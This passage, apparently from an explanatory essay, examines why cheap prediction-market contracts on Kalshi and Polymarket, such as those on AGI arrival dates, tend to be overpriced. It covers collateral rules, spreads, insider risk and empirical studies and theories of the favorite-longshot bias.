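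The figure of 0.5% is too low for some people, though. Members outside the United States get no interest, and neither do those with less than $250. Professional traders may also have more profitable uses for their money. A trader who expects 10% a year from other bets gives up about 6.5 points even on Kalshi, so for her, a contract on an impossible event isn't worth selling below 17 cents. The people most able to correct a price often have the most profitable alternatives. Still, one patient member with enough money can push the price down, and that member needs no skill beyond recognizing a bad bet.

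### Positions that share collateral

When at most one of several contracts can pay, a trader who sells them can lose on only one. Kalshi's *Collateral Return* gives an example with three candidates for Secretary of State. A trader buys No on one candidate for 60 cents and on another for 70. At least one of the two will pay a dollar, so she can lose at most 30 cents. Kalshi returns the dollar immediately and keeps only the 30 cents. A longer Kalshi post, *Collateral return*, mentions dates as another case, with one contract for a bill becoming law in February and another for March.

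Suppose an exclusive ladder has ten rungs at 3 cents each. Buying No on one of them ties up 97 cents to earn 3. Buying No on all ten costs $9.70, but at least nine will pay $1 each, so Kalshi returns $9 and the trader has 70 cents at stake to earn 30. This is the same bet as selling a single contract at 30 cents that covers all ten periods. With shared collateral, splitting one outcome into many cheap contracts therefore doesn't tie up more of the trader's money.

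Sharing collateral doesn't remove the cost of waiting, which now applies to the rungs' combined price. If the exchange pays no interest and all ten rungs are impossible, their prices can add up to 11.4 cents with 3.08 years left before anyone wants to sell the whole set. That averages 1.1 cents per rung, compared with up to 11.4 cents for a rung sold on its own. Sharing collateral should therefore help keep longshots cheap, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that longshot buyers on Polymarket lost at least as much where sellers could share collateral as where they couldn't.

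A trader who sells two contracts on a cumulative ladder must post full collateral for both, because both pay out if the event happens before the earlier deadline. Kalshi shares collateral only between Yes on the wider contract and No on the narrower one, which for dates means Yes on the later deadline and No on the earlier. That pair always pays at least a dollar.

Suppose traders are bidding 5 cents for "before 2028" and others are offering "before 2030" at 4. Someone can buy No on the first for 95 cents and Yes on the second for 4, or 99 cents in total. Without shared collateral, she may have to wait until the end of 2027 for a profit of one cent, which is less than she would earn in interest on cash. With shared collateral, Kalshi returns the guaranteed dollar at once, so she keeps her cent (less fees) and still receives a second dollar if the event happens in 2028 or 2029.

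That trade keeps the rungs' prices in order but doesn't bring them down to the right level. If both rungs trade at 3 cents when both should trade at 1, there is no riskless profit, and anyone who wants to correct the prices has to put up nearly the full dollar on each. Kalshi also decides which groups of contracts are eligible for sharing, and new members have to switch the feature on. Getting out of half of a pair can also take cash. In Kalshi's example, a trader who sells one of her No contracts for 90 cents ends up with 10 cents less in available funds, because she has already received the dollar it might have paid.

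Polymarket's *Mutually exclusive collateral return* describes a similar arrangement on its American exchange for people who sell several outcomes when only one of them can occur.

### A small gain against a near-total loss

Even if traders earned interest on their stakes and the contract settled without delay, selling at 3 cents would mean risking 97 cents to win 3. A trader with log utility, the attitude to risk in Whelan's model of fees, should still put two thirds of her wealth into No if she thinks the chance is 1% and the contract settles tomorrow. If she thinks it is 2.5%, she should put in one sixth, and at 3% nothing. So ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain why a trader would refuse the bet altogether. Doubt about her own estimate is a better explanation. An error of two percentage points turns a good bet into a worthless one, and with a one-off event like AGI she has no record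 of similar cases to check her estimate against.

She also has to estimate the chance that the exchange will rule Yes, which can differ from the chance that the event happens. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, writes that trouble usually comes from ambiguous outcomes and contract language that doesn't match what happened. In January 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" in its earnings interview. Three minutes in, one of Netflix's chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes jumped. The rules required the exact phrase, and as traders noticed this, Yes fell from roughly 90 cents to below 40 cents over the next 40 minutes.

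In that case a strict reading of the rules hurt the buyers. Someone selling an AGI contract has to worry that the rules will be read generously, or that the contract will pay when a company merely announces that it has built AGI. If she sees a 2% chance of a payout for either reason, Yes is worth 2 cents to her even if she is certain that nobody will build AGI by the deadline.

The exchange might also fail or freeze withdrawals. Kalshi has to hold enough money in segregated accounts to cover every possible payout, so traders there don't depend on the losers' ability to pay. But nobody can rule out hacks, legal trouble or fraud over many years. An illustrative 1% yearly risk of losing everything has about the same effect as forgoing another percentage point of interest each year. Over 3.08 years, that makes it unprofitable on average to sell Yes on an impossible event for less than about 3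 cents. Buyers of Yes face the same risk, but at that price they have only 3 cents on the exchange, compared with the seller's 97.

### How wide are spreads on cheap contracts?

Thin order books could be another deterrent, since a seller who takes the best bid gives up half the spread. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured spreads on Polymarket in February and March 2026. The median spread was 18.18% among 33 markets with an average midpoint below 10 cents and 4% among those between 40 and 60 cents, so cheap contracts look more than four times as expensive to trade.

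However, Dubach's figures give the spread as a percentage of the midpoint. In cents, the cheap contracts had the narrower spread. At a midpoint of 5.5 cents, 1,818 basis points is 1 cent, and at 50 cents, 400 basis points is 2 cents. The cheap group's quartiles, 1,176 and 4,000 basis points, are also exactly what a one-cent spread would give at midpoints of 8.5 and 2.5 cents.

The paper calls these numbers half-spreads in one place and full spreads in another, but Dubach confirms in a later summary that they are full spreads. He thinks they arise because market makers can gain little and lose a lot on a cheap contract. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern may be the minimum price step, since a spread can't be narrower than one cent when prices move in one-cent steps. The sample is also small. The 21 markets between 30 and 40 cents had a median spread of 2,581 basis points, or about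 9 cents, and there is no obvious reason they should be the hardest to trade.

If the bid is 5 cents and the ask is 6, a seller who won't wait gets 5 cents, half a cent below the midpoint. If she wants to leave before settlement and prices haven't changed, she buys the contract back at 6 and loses 1 cent, a fifth of the most she could have earned. A seller who posts an offer and holds to settlement avoids crossing the spread at all. After controlling for volume, category and age, Dubach found more orders in markets with prices near 0 or 1. But most of his markets concerned cryptocurrency or sports, so a contract on AGI in the 2030s could have far fewer.

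### Selling to someone who knows

The buyer of a cheap contract may know something the seller doesn't. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, looked for informed trading in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Orders of a given size moved the price more in markets about a single company or person than in markets about broad quantities, such as inflation or stock indexes. In the first group, the price then stayed at its new level, as one would expect if the traders knew something.

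One of their cases is a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members traded on the news. The price of Yes fell from roughly 70 cents to 30 as they bought No, and Bezos did not attend. With an AGI contract, the danger to a seller is instead that employees of an AI company could learn of an announcement before it is public and buy Yes while it is still cheap.

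A market maker in company shares who trades with an insider typically loses a few cents and can get out. On a prediction market, she can lose the full difference between the sale price and the final payout. If she sells Yes at 57 cents to someone who knows the event will happen, she loses 43 cents, while the half-spreads that Bartlett and O'Hara measured on Kalshi average about 3 cents. If she sells at 3 cents, she loses 97. Even if every contract she sells to other buyers at that price expires worthless, she loses money overall once more than 3% of her sales go to insiders.

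Makers nevertheless earned more in the markets with more informed trading. Before fees, they made 1.91 cents per contract in markets about a single company or person, and 0.82 cents in the others. They earned more in the single-company and single-person markets because other traders overpaid for Yes in them, by 4.5 percentage points in the average market.

Bartlett and O'Hara split the makers' trades into those that sold Yes and those that bought it. A maker who had only sold Yes would have earned $9.91 million across 14,988 markets, more than double the $4.58 million that makers earned from both sides. But her results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and her profit relative to that variation would have been a third lower. All of the markets in her worst fifth settled Yes. The Yes contracts that makers bought protected them by paying off in those markets.

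A seller who sees the news coming can't easily close her position, because other traders are trying to buy Yes at the same time and the price has already risen. She also can't borrow against the position, so her money stays tied up. Bartlett and O'Hara found in Polymarket's records that makers held 92% of their positions in single-event markets until settlement.

Many of these Kalshi contracts concern a particular game or earnings call, so long waits can't be the main reason they stay overpriced. Selling Yes was still profitable on average, so the risk of trading against insiders made the trade less attractive but not a bad one. That average comes from thousands of separate markets, whereas there are only a few contracts on AGI, and one announcement could make every contract with a later deadline pay out at once.

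## How large is the favorite-longshot bias in betting and prediction markets?

Richard Griffith first described the favorite-longshot bias in 1949, in American horse racing, and economists have measured it at racetracks ever since. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers every horse that started a race in the United States from 1992 to 2001, a total of 6.4 million starts and roughly ten times as many as any earlier study had. Someone who bet the same amount on every horse at odds of 100/1 or longer would have lost about 61% of the money. Betting on horses at random would have lost 23%, and betting on the favorite in every race 5.5%. All three strategies lose because the track keeps part of what people bet, and the bias is the difference between their losses.

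At odds of 100/1, a winning bet of $1 returns $101, so the bet is equivalent to a contract at just under 1 cent. If people who back a horse at those odds lose 61% on average, the horse wins about 0.39% of the time, or once in 260 races. The odds overstate its chance by 0.6 percentage points. People who backed horses at 4/1 lost only about 18%, but odds of 4/1 are equivalent to a price of 20 cents, and 18% of 20 cents is 3.6 points. The error in probability is six times larger for the 4/1 horse, even though its backers lose a much smaller share of their money. (Some of each error is the track's cut.)

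Snowberg and Wolfers found the same pattern in 2.7 million starts in Australia and 380,000 in Britain, although these countries and the United States set odds differently. American tracks pool bets and divide the pool among the winners, British bookmakers quote their own odds, and Australia has both systems. Older estimates, going back to Griffith's, show nearly the same curve. The known exceptions at the racetrack are in Hong Kong, where two studies of about 5,300 races in total found no bias, and in Japan, in a sample of 1,738 races.

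The larger dataset did not support some other claims about racing. Thaler and Ziemba, in a 1988 survey of racetrack betting, suggested that people who bet on extreme favorites make a profit. Snowberg and Wolfers found no such profit in any of their datasets. Earlier small-sample studies also reported that the bias gets worse in the last race of the day, when most bettors are behind and want to win their money back. In the larger dataset, the bias in the last race was not significantly different from the bias in other races.

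In some American sports the bias runs the other way, so that favorites are the worse bet. Moshrefi cites studies that found this in bets on the winner of baseball and ice hockey games, and in some bets on the margin of victory. In Moshrefi's own data on Kalshi's sports contracts, prices matched outcomes closely for most of a game. Bürgi and colleagues report that Berg and Rietz (2019) found no favorite-longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that limited how much each person could stake and charged no fees. The racetrack figures therefore can't simply be applied to a modern exchange.

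### The last ten days of a Kalshi contract

Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts that were open for at least a day, had at least $1,000 in trades and ended with a spread of no more than 20 cents. For each contract they recorded the last price before trading closed and the price at daily intervals before that, going back up to ten days. Most of these contracts were short-lived. Only a closing price was available for 19,338 of them, and 6,754 had prices for the full ten days.

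People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. People who bought above 50 cents made a small profit. Across all contracts, the average return before fees was −20%, even though every dollar one trader loses before fees goes to another. This can happen because the figure is an average of percentages. Suppose one trader buys Yes at 5 cents, another buys the matching No at 95 cents, and the event doesn't happen. The first has a return of −100% and the second +5.3%, which average to −47%, although together they have the same amount of money they started with.

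Takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%. Part of the takers' loss comes from paying the spread and the fee, and from buying more of the cheap contracts (56% of those at 10 cents or less). But makers paid no fee in this period and did not have to cross the spread, and they lost money on cheap contracts too. So cheap contracts were overpriced even for the buyers who got the best terms. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

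### From a Kalshi price to a probability

The figure of 60% covers every price from 1 to 10 cents, so it can't tell a reader what a particular price means. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the data, and the line gives an estimate for each price. Let *P* be the price of Yes in cents, and let *Y* be 100 if the contract pays and 0 if it doesn't. The line is

*Y* − *P* = *α* + *ψP* + noise.

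The left side is the buyer's gain before fees. If prices equaled probabilities, the gain would average zero at every price, so *α* and *ψ* would both be zero. With a favorite-longshot bias, *α* is negative and *ψ* is positive. Buyers then lose money on average at low prices, and as the price rises, the loss shrinks and eventually becomes a gain.

They fitted the line separately for different kinds of contract. The last two columns of this table add the line's average gain to prices of 5 and 95 cents, to show how often such contracts pay:

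| Kind of contract | *α* (cents) | *ψ* | Chance at 5 cents | Chance at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.736 | 0.034 | 3.4% | 96.5% |
| Only contract on its event | −0.595 | 0.045 | 4.6% | 98.7% |
| Several contracts, any number can pay | −1.839 | 0.036 | 3.3% | 96.6% |
| Only one can pay, depends on a number | −1.637 | 0.014 | 3.4% | 94.7% |
| Only one can pay, other | −1.916 | 0.020 | 3.2% | 95.0% |

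Cumulative ladders belong in the third row, along with other sets in which more than one contract can pay, such as a list of phrases the chair of the Federal Reserve might use at a press conference. For a 5-cent contract in this group, the average gain is −1.839 + 0.036 × 5, or about −1.66 cents. The contract therefore pays about 3.3% of the time, and its buyers lose about a third of their money on average. The sampling error in *α* alone could move the 3.3% by about a percentage point in either direction.

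At 3 cents, the line gives a 1.3% chance, so buyers lose 58% on average. At 1 cent it gives −0.8%, which is impossible. The estimate is negative at every price below about 1.8 cents because a straight line can't flatten out as it approaches zero. Bürgi and colleagues use the line to test whether prices are unbiased, and an impossible value doesn't invalidate that test. But the line is unsuitable for converting very low prices into probabilities. Even the estimate at 3 cents depends heavily on the assumption that the relationship is linear.

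The line also helps explain the average loss of over 60%. It gives a loss of only 15% at 10 cents, so most of the 60% must come from the cheapest contracts in the group, whose buyers lost nearly everything. Marking down a 10-cent price by 60% would give 4%, while the line gives 8.5%.

Exclusive ladders look much like the others at 5 cents, but at 95 cents the upward correction disappears. In the group that depends on a number, such as economic growth between 2% and 4%, the chance given by the line is below the price all the way up to 99 cents. The error there looks more like a general tendency to overpay for Yes than a bias against favorites.

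More trading did little to remove the bias. At closing prices, the line implies that a 5-cent contract has a 3.5% chance of paying out in the busiest fifth of contracts and a 2.8% chance in the quietest fifth. Larger trades didn't help either. The line was steepest for the fifth of contracts with the largest average trade.

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025, because *ψ* fell to 0.021 from 0.048 the year before. But *α* hardly changed, from −1.79 to −1.85, and *α* matters most for cheap contracts. The two lines give these chances:

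| Price of Yes | Chance in 2024 | Chance in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 95 cents | 97.8% | 95.1% |

Expensive Yes contracts and the cheap No contracts on the other side of them became more accurately priced, but cheap Yes contracts were as overpriced as before. This may not last, because the 2025 data cover only four months, during which trading on Kalshi grew a great deal as it began to take bets on sports. Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that the biases will decline over time, though for cheap Yes contracts the decline had not started by April 2025.

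### Cheap Yes and cheap No

If people overpay for Yes in particular, the two tails of a cumulative ladder will have different errors, because the early tail is a Yes price and the late tail is a No price.

Jonathan Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* covers 72.1 million trades on Kalshi from 2021 to 2025, worth $18.26 billion. Buyers who paid 1 cent for Yes lost 41% on average, while those who paid 1 cent for No gained 23%. So Yes contracts at 1 cent paid out about 0.59% of the time, and No contracts at 1 cent about 1.23% of the time. If contracts on AGI dates followed the same pattern, a 1-cent Yes on an early date would overstate the chance of AGI by then by about 0.4 percentage points, and a 1-cent No on a late date would understate the chance that AGI has not arrived by then by about 0.2 points.

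Becker also found that contracts at 5 cents paid out 4.18% of the time, so their buyers lost 16% on average, half the loss on the line for non-exclusive contracts. The results may differ partly because Becker's data run through all of 2025, while those of Bürgi and colleagues stop in April and leave out markets that reset every hour. The weighting may also matter, since an average over trades gives the busiest contracts far more influence than an average over contracts does.

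Weighting probably also explains why Becker's takers lost only 1.12% and his makers gained 1.12%. The two figures should match, since one side's loss is the other's gain. The losses of 31.5% and 9.6% are averages of percentage returns, so a 1-cent purchase counts as much as a 99-cent one.

### Three averages of the same Polymarket trades

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They compared the price of each purchase with the contract's final payout, as if every buyer had held to settlement, ignoring fees. They counted any purchase below 10 cents as a longshot, whether Yes or No. In contracts that had settled, longshots made up 18% of purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent, or about $274 million.

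Their main result depends on how they average. Polymarket groups related contracts under a heading that it calls an event, so that a presidential election is one event with a contract for each candidate. The average can give equal weight to each contract, each dollar or each event:

| What counts equally | Return on longshots | 95% interval | Error in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
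| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

A positive error means that longshots won more often than their prices implied. In the middle row, the error weights each share bought equally because it has to measure probability rather than money. Purchases at 90 cents or more made a profit of between 0.3% and 0.8% on all three averages.

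Grouping contracts by event can change the sign of the average return. Suppose one event has a single longshot contract that returned 20%, and another has nine that each returned −10%. The average return is −7% across contracts but +5% across events, because averaging by event gives the nine losing contracts together the same weight as the one winner. If buyers put 99% of their money into the second event, the average return per dollar is −9.7%.

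On Polymarket, events with more than 25 contracts make up less than 1% of events but hold 15% of the contracts with longshot purchases, and those contracts lost 34% on average. Weighting each event equally, instead of each contract, raises the average return by 10.3 points. Weighting events by the money spent on longshots then lowers it by 23.4 points, because buyers spent most in the events with the worst returns.

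The positive average return per event comes from events with two to five contracts. These made up about 23,000 of the 246,000 events, and longshots in them returned 47% on average. Without them, the average event would have returned about −0.4%. Many of them may be sports matches, since the typical sports event has three contracts and longshots in sports did not lose money. The average per contract is the more natural guide for reading a date ladder, which is a single event with several contracts.

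The return per dollar has the widest interval because a winning 1-cent contract pays 100 times its price, so a few wins can shift the average a lot. The average longshot purchase cost 1.17 cents. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe removed purchases at 2 cents or less, the remaining longshots lost 23.8% per dollar, with an interval from −34.7% to −12.8%. The loss per dollar at prices between 2 and 10 cents is therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

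### How buyers can lose when contracts pay too often

In the first row of the table, the average return to longshot buyers across contracts is negative, even though longshots paid out more often, on average, than their prices implied. This can happen when averaging over contracts with different prices, but not within a single contract, where the return is the error divided by the price and so has the same sign as the error.

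Suppose half of the contracts in a sample trade at 1 cent and pay 0.5% of the time, so their error is −0.5 points and their return is −50%. The other half trade at 8 cents and pay 10% of the time, so their error is +2 points and their return is +25%. The average error is +0.75 points, but the average return is −12.5%. Return is the error divided by the price, so the 0.5-point error at 1 cent lowers the average return more than the 2-point error at 8 cents raises it.

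The loss of 19.3% per dollar is an error of 0.23 percentage points divided by an average price of 1.17 cents. Giving each contract equal weight, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the largest errors in the middle of the price range. Purchases at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and purchases at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. At prices below 10 cents, the error never exceeded 0.53 points in either direction.

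The returns also depend on the price cutoff for a longshot. For purchases below 5 cents, the return is −0.5% per contract, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and +8% per event. For all purchases below 20 cents, it is −14.9% per contract and −4.9% per event. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the bias on Polymarket gets steadily worse as the price falls.

### Technology contracts and other subjects

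Returns on longshots also differed by subject. Longshots in politics lost 16% per contract and 46% per dollar, and those in cryptocurrency lost 15% and 13%. In weather they lost 25% per contract but gained 25% per dollar. In finance they lost 72% per dollar, although the loss per contract was under 3% and could have been due to chance. Sports, which made up more than half of contracts, had no loss on either measure.

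In technology, the category that probably includes AGI, longshots lost 20.7% per contract (interval −35.7% to −5.6%) and 18.9% per dollar (interval −42.3% to +4.5%). Favorites gained about 0.8% on both measures. This looks like an ordinary favorite-longshot bias, but technology is one of the smallest categories, with 3,647 contracts that had longshot purchases and about 1% of the money. It includes every technology question that Polymarket listed, and a question that settled within a week may have little in common with one about the 2030s. The sample also excludes contracts that had not settled by March 29, 2026, including any AGI contracts with later deadlines that were still open.

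### Fees, collateral and who accepts the offer

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe then split the longshot purchases by trading conditions that might keep prices too high:

| Longshot purchases | Return per contract | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Contract without a trading fee | −5.2% | −20.8% |
| Contract with a trading fee | −13.0% | +10.0% |
| Sellers can't share collateral | −5.9% | −9.8% |
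| Sellers can share collateral | −7.8% | −25.8% |
| Buyer posted an offer | −3.5% | −17.6% |
| Buyer accepted a seller's offer | −31.2% | −22.2% |

If fees kept sellers away, contracts with fees should be more overpriced. They were when contracts were weighted equally, but not when they were weighted by dollars, and buyers of longshots lost money on both measures even where there was no fee. Their losses were also no smaller where sellers could share collateral. Neither comparison is a clean test, because each compares different contracts rather than the same contracts before and after a rule change. For instance, Polymarket shares collateral only on exclusive outcomes, and those contracts may attract different buyers. Most of the intervals around the returns per dollar also include zero.

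The largest gap in losses is between buyers who accepted a seller's price and buyers who posted an offer and waited. Those who accepted a seller's price lost nine times as much per contract but nearly the same amount per dollar. Buyers who waited still lost 17.6% per dollar, with an interval that excludes zero, so impatience can't be the whole explanation.

Patient buyers may lose money because sellers accept their offers just after bad news, before the buyers can withdraw them. If so, the price should fall soon after the purchase. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested this by following the same longshot purchases over time. After a day, the purchases were worth 6.6% more than the buyers had paid, judging by the prices of later trades. By settlement, they were worth 36.3% less than the buyers had paid. The test doesn't rule the explanation out, because it includes only contracts that kept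 trading, and the buyers could not necessarily have sold at those later prices.

Buyers lost money on longshots in both heavily and lightly traded contracts, and at every level of experience. They lost 28.7% of each dollar in the contracts with the most earlier trading, and between 4% and 7% in the rest. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted accounts into five groups by experience. The two least experienced groups lost 38% and 44% of each dollar they spent on longshots, and the other three lost between 21% and 24%. Some accounts repeatedly buy longshots. The 10% of accounts that most favored them over the previous six months made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. But they lost 22% on those purchases, only slightly more than the 20% that other accounts lost.

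### What a price of 3 or 5 cents has meant

The results are easier to compare at a single price. These are three estimates of how often a contract at 5 cents has paid, with the buyer's loss before fees:

| Data | Chance at 5 cents | Error in points | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürgi and colleagues, non-exclusive contracts on Kalshi | 3.3% | 1.7 | 33% |
| Becker, all Kalshi trades | 4.18% | 0.8 | 16% |
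| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, Polymarket | 4.5% or more | 0.5 or less | about 10% or less |

The highest estimate of the error is more than three times the lowest, but all of them are below two percentage points.

Suppose a contract trades at 3 cents and is worth 1. According to the Kalshi line, a 3-cent contract has a 1.3% chance of paying out, so the bias could account for nearly all of the 2-cent excess. On Polymarket, the error below 10 cents was never more than about half a point, so the bias could account for only about a quarter of the excess. The Kalshi estimate is less reliable here, because 3 cents is close to the price at which the line turns negative. But that estimate comes from the group that includes cumulative ladders, while the Polymarket figure mixes every kind of contract, and cheap Yes with cheap No. All the Kalshi prices behind the line also date from the last ten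 days of trading, when a seller has almost no time to wait for her money.

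## What causes the favorite-longshot bias?

Bets on racehorses at odds of 1/1 return an average of 85 cents per dollar, while bets at 30/1 return 63 cents, according to *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018). Economists first explained this gap by supposing bettors enjoy risk. More recent work attributes it to errors in judging small probabilities. Other explanations involve insiders, private tips, disagreement among traders and the cost of keeping a market liquid.

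The meaning of a 5-cent price depends on which explanation is right. If buyers misjudge the odds, the price reflects their mistaken beliefs. But if they enjoy betting at long odds, they may pay 5 cents knowing that the contract is worth less.

### A taste for long odds or a mistaken chance

Suppose a horse with a 10% chance of winning trades at 12 cents and a horse with a 1% chance trades at 2 cents. A dollar bet on the likelier horse returns $8.33 one time in ten, or 83 cents on average. A dollar bet on the longshot returns $50 one time in a hundred, or 50 cents on average.

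Someone who loves risk could like a 10% chance of $8.33 and a 1% chance of $50 equally, but she would have to value the $50 ten times as much as the $8.33, although it is only six times as much money. Someone who misjudges small chances could also like both bets equally. If she takes the 10% for 12% and the 1% for 2%, each bet looks fair to her. A suitable taste for risk can explain any prices on winners, and so can a suitable misjudgment of chances. Bets on winners therefore can't show which theory is right.

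Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets to test whether bettors love risk or misjudge probabilities. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in order, a quinella if she names them in either order, and a trifecta if she names the first three in order. Suppose a $1 exacta requires one horse to win, which has a 10% chance, and another to come second, which has a 10% chance if the first horse wins. The true chance of both is 1%. A risk lover who knows this will pay 2 cents, as she would for any other 1% chance. Someone who misjudges each 10% chance as 12% will multiply 12% by 12% and pay 1.44 cents. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted both theories to the prices of bets on winners and tested how well each predicted the prices of these other bets. The evidence favored misjudgment.

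The test assumes that people who misjudge chances misjudge each step separately. If they instead worked out the total chance correctly and then mistook the 1% for 2%, they would pay 2 cents, just as risk lovers would. So the result counts against both risk love and this second kind of misjudgment.

On Polymarket, the evidence for misjudgment is mixed. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, purchases between 4 and 50 cents paid out less often than their prices implied in every price band, and purchases at 50 cents or more paid out more often. People who overrate small chances and underrate large ones would produce this pattern. But the errors were largest in the middle of the price range, whereas psychological theories predict the worst misjudgments near 0 and 100%. Below 4 cents, purchases paid out more often than their prices implied in some cases and less often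 in others.

The errors in prediction markets are also much smaller than those in the laboratory. According to the formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted in 1992 to people's choices between gambles, people treat a 5% chance as if it were about 13%. For 5-cent contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, every estimate of the mispricing is below 2 percentage points. Sports contracts on Polymarket show no bias, which is hard to explain with a theory about how people in general think. Perhaps sports bettors do better because they can look up bookmakers' odds on the same game.

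If a taste for long odds causes the bias, some people should buy longshots repeatedly, and some Polymarket accounts do. Among the 10% of accounts that most favored longshots, 30% of those that could be ranked again six months later were still in the top 10%, three times the share expected by chance.

But these accounts did about as badly as other longshot buyers, and on longshots apparently held until settlement they did better, losing about 35% of their money while everyone else lost about 55%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that nothing in the data supports the idea that an identifiable group with unusual tastes sustains the bias. That seems too strong. If a minority who love long odds push a contract from 3 cents to 5, everyone who buys it at 5 cents overpays by the same amount, whatever their reasons. We would therefore expect similar losses even if the minority caused the overpricing.

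### Insiders and private tips

In articles published from 1991 to 1993, the economist Hyun Song Shin explained the bias as a bookmaker's protection against insiders, without assuming that anyone likes risk or misjudges it. In his model, a bookmaker takes bets from ordinary bettors and from a few insiders who already know the result. Insiders cost the bookmaker most when a longshot wins, because each dollar they bet at 5 cents pays $20, compared with $1.05 at 95 cents. The bookmaker therefore raises the price of longshots proportionally more.

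Suppose 2% of the money comes from insiders, roughly Shin's own estimate for British racing, and ordinary bettors divide their money in line with the true chances. If the bookmaker breaks even on average, Shin's formula gives these prices for a contest with two outcomes:

| True chance | Bookmaker's price | Ordinary bettor's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 cents | 43% |
| 5% | 5.9 cents | 16% |
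| 95% | 95.9 cents | 1% |

The model fits British racing, where bookmakers set the odds. It doesn't explain why the bias looks much the same at American tracks, which have no bookmaker to protect. Kalshi and Polymarket have no bookmaker either, but traders who post offers to sell cheap contracts there face the same danger from insiders and could raise their prices for the same reason. That would explain why people who accept a seller's price lose money, but buyers who post their own offers also lost money on cheap contracts on both exchanges, even though they choose the price themselves.

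Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen proposed another explanation, for pools in which everyone bets at the last moment without seeing what the others do. Imagine two horses that look equally good. Each bettor gets a private tip that is right 60% of the time and bets a dollar on the horse it names. Each bet is therefore a piece of evidence, and the pool's odds depend only on how the money divides. In every row of this table, the odds imply that the less popular horse has a 40% chance:

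| Bets on the favorite | Bets on the longshot | Longshot's true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 31% |
| 12 | 8 | 16% |
| 60 | 40 | 0.03% |

The odds are right when three of five bettors back the favorite, but they are the same when sixty of a hundred do, even though a lead of twenty independent tips is overwhelming evidence for the favorite. The bias should therefore grow with the number of informed bettors. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out that their results fit this prediction, because longshot buyers lost the most per dollar in the contracts with the most earlier trading. But on Kalshi, the least traded contracts had the strongest bias. The theory also assumes that bettors can't respond to one another. On an exchange, someone who notices the sixty-forty split can keep buying the favorite until its price reflects that evidence.

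### Why a price need not equal the average belief

Traders who disagree can also produce a bias. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about their average profit and can't influence the price. Each has the same amount of money and puts all of it on whichever side looks like the better bet. Let the price of Yes be *P*. A dollar buys 1/*P* Yes contracts or 1/(1 − *P*) No contracts. The numbers of Yes and No contracts have to match, which happens only when a share *P* of the money is on Yes. So at a price of 70 cents, 70% of traders think the chance is above 70% (Marginal Revolution, *The Predictions of Prediction Markets*, 2004). At 5 cents, only 5% of traders think the chance is above 5%.

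The price doesn't reveal how far above or below it their beliefs lie. The average belief is lowest when the buyers of Yes think the chance is barely above *P* and everyone else thinks it is zero. The average is then

*P* × *P* + (1 − *P*) × 0 = *P*².

It is highest when the buyers of Yes are certain that the event will happen and everyone else thinks the chance is barely below *P*:

*P* × 1 + (1 − *P*) × *P* = 2*P* − *P*².

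The price is halfway between these limits. At a price of 5 cents, the average belief could be anything from 0.25% to 9.75%, and at 3 cents, anything from 0.09% to 5.91%.

Disagreement of this kind can push up the price of a longshot even when people are right on the whole. Suppose the true chance is 5% and the median trader knows it. At a price of 5 cents, half the money would go to Yes, but the contracts match only if 5% of it does. The price has to rise until most would-be buyers drop out, so it reflects the views of the remaining optimists. In 1977, Mukhtar Ali gave a similar explanation for the bias at racetracks. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe think it fits their data, since any trader could be an optimist in some market, but they did not test it.

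Manski's traders bet everything they have, which few people do. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, replied to an early version of the paper that the price also depends on how much people dislike risk, and that realistic amounts of caution bring it close to the average belief. With log utility, a trader with wealth *w* who believes the chance is *π* buys

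*w*(*π* − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *P*))

If each trader has wealth *w* and believes the event has probability *π*, suppose they buy Yes contracts at price *P* in proportion to *w*(*π* − *P*), or No contracts if this is negative. Purchases of Yes and No balance when the sum of *w*(*π* − *P*) over all traders is zero, which makes the price equal to the wealth-weighted average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, set out conditions under which price and average belief coincide, and found that the two are usually close under other assumptions.

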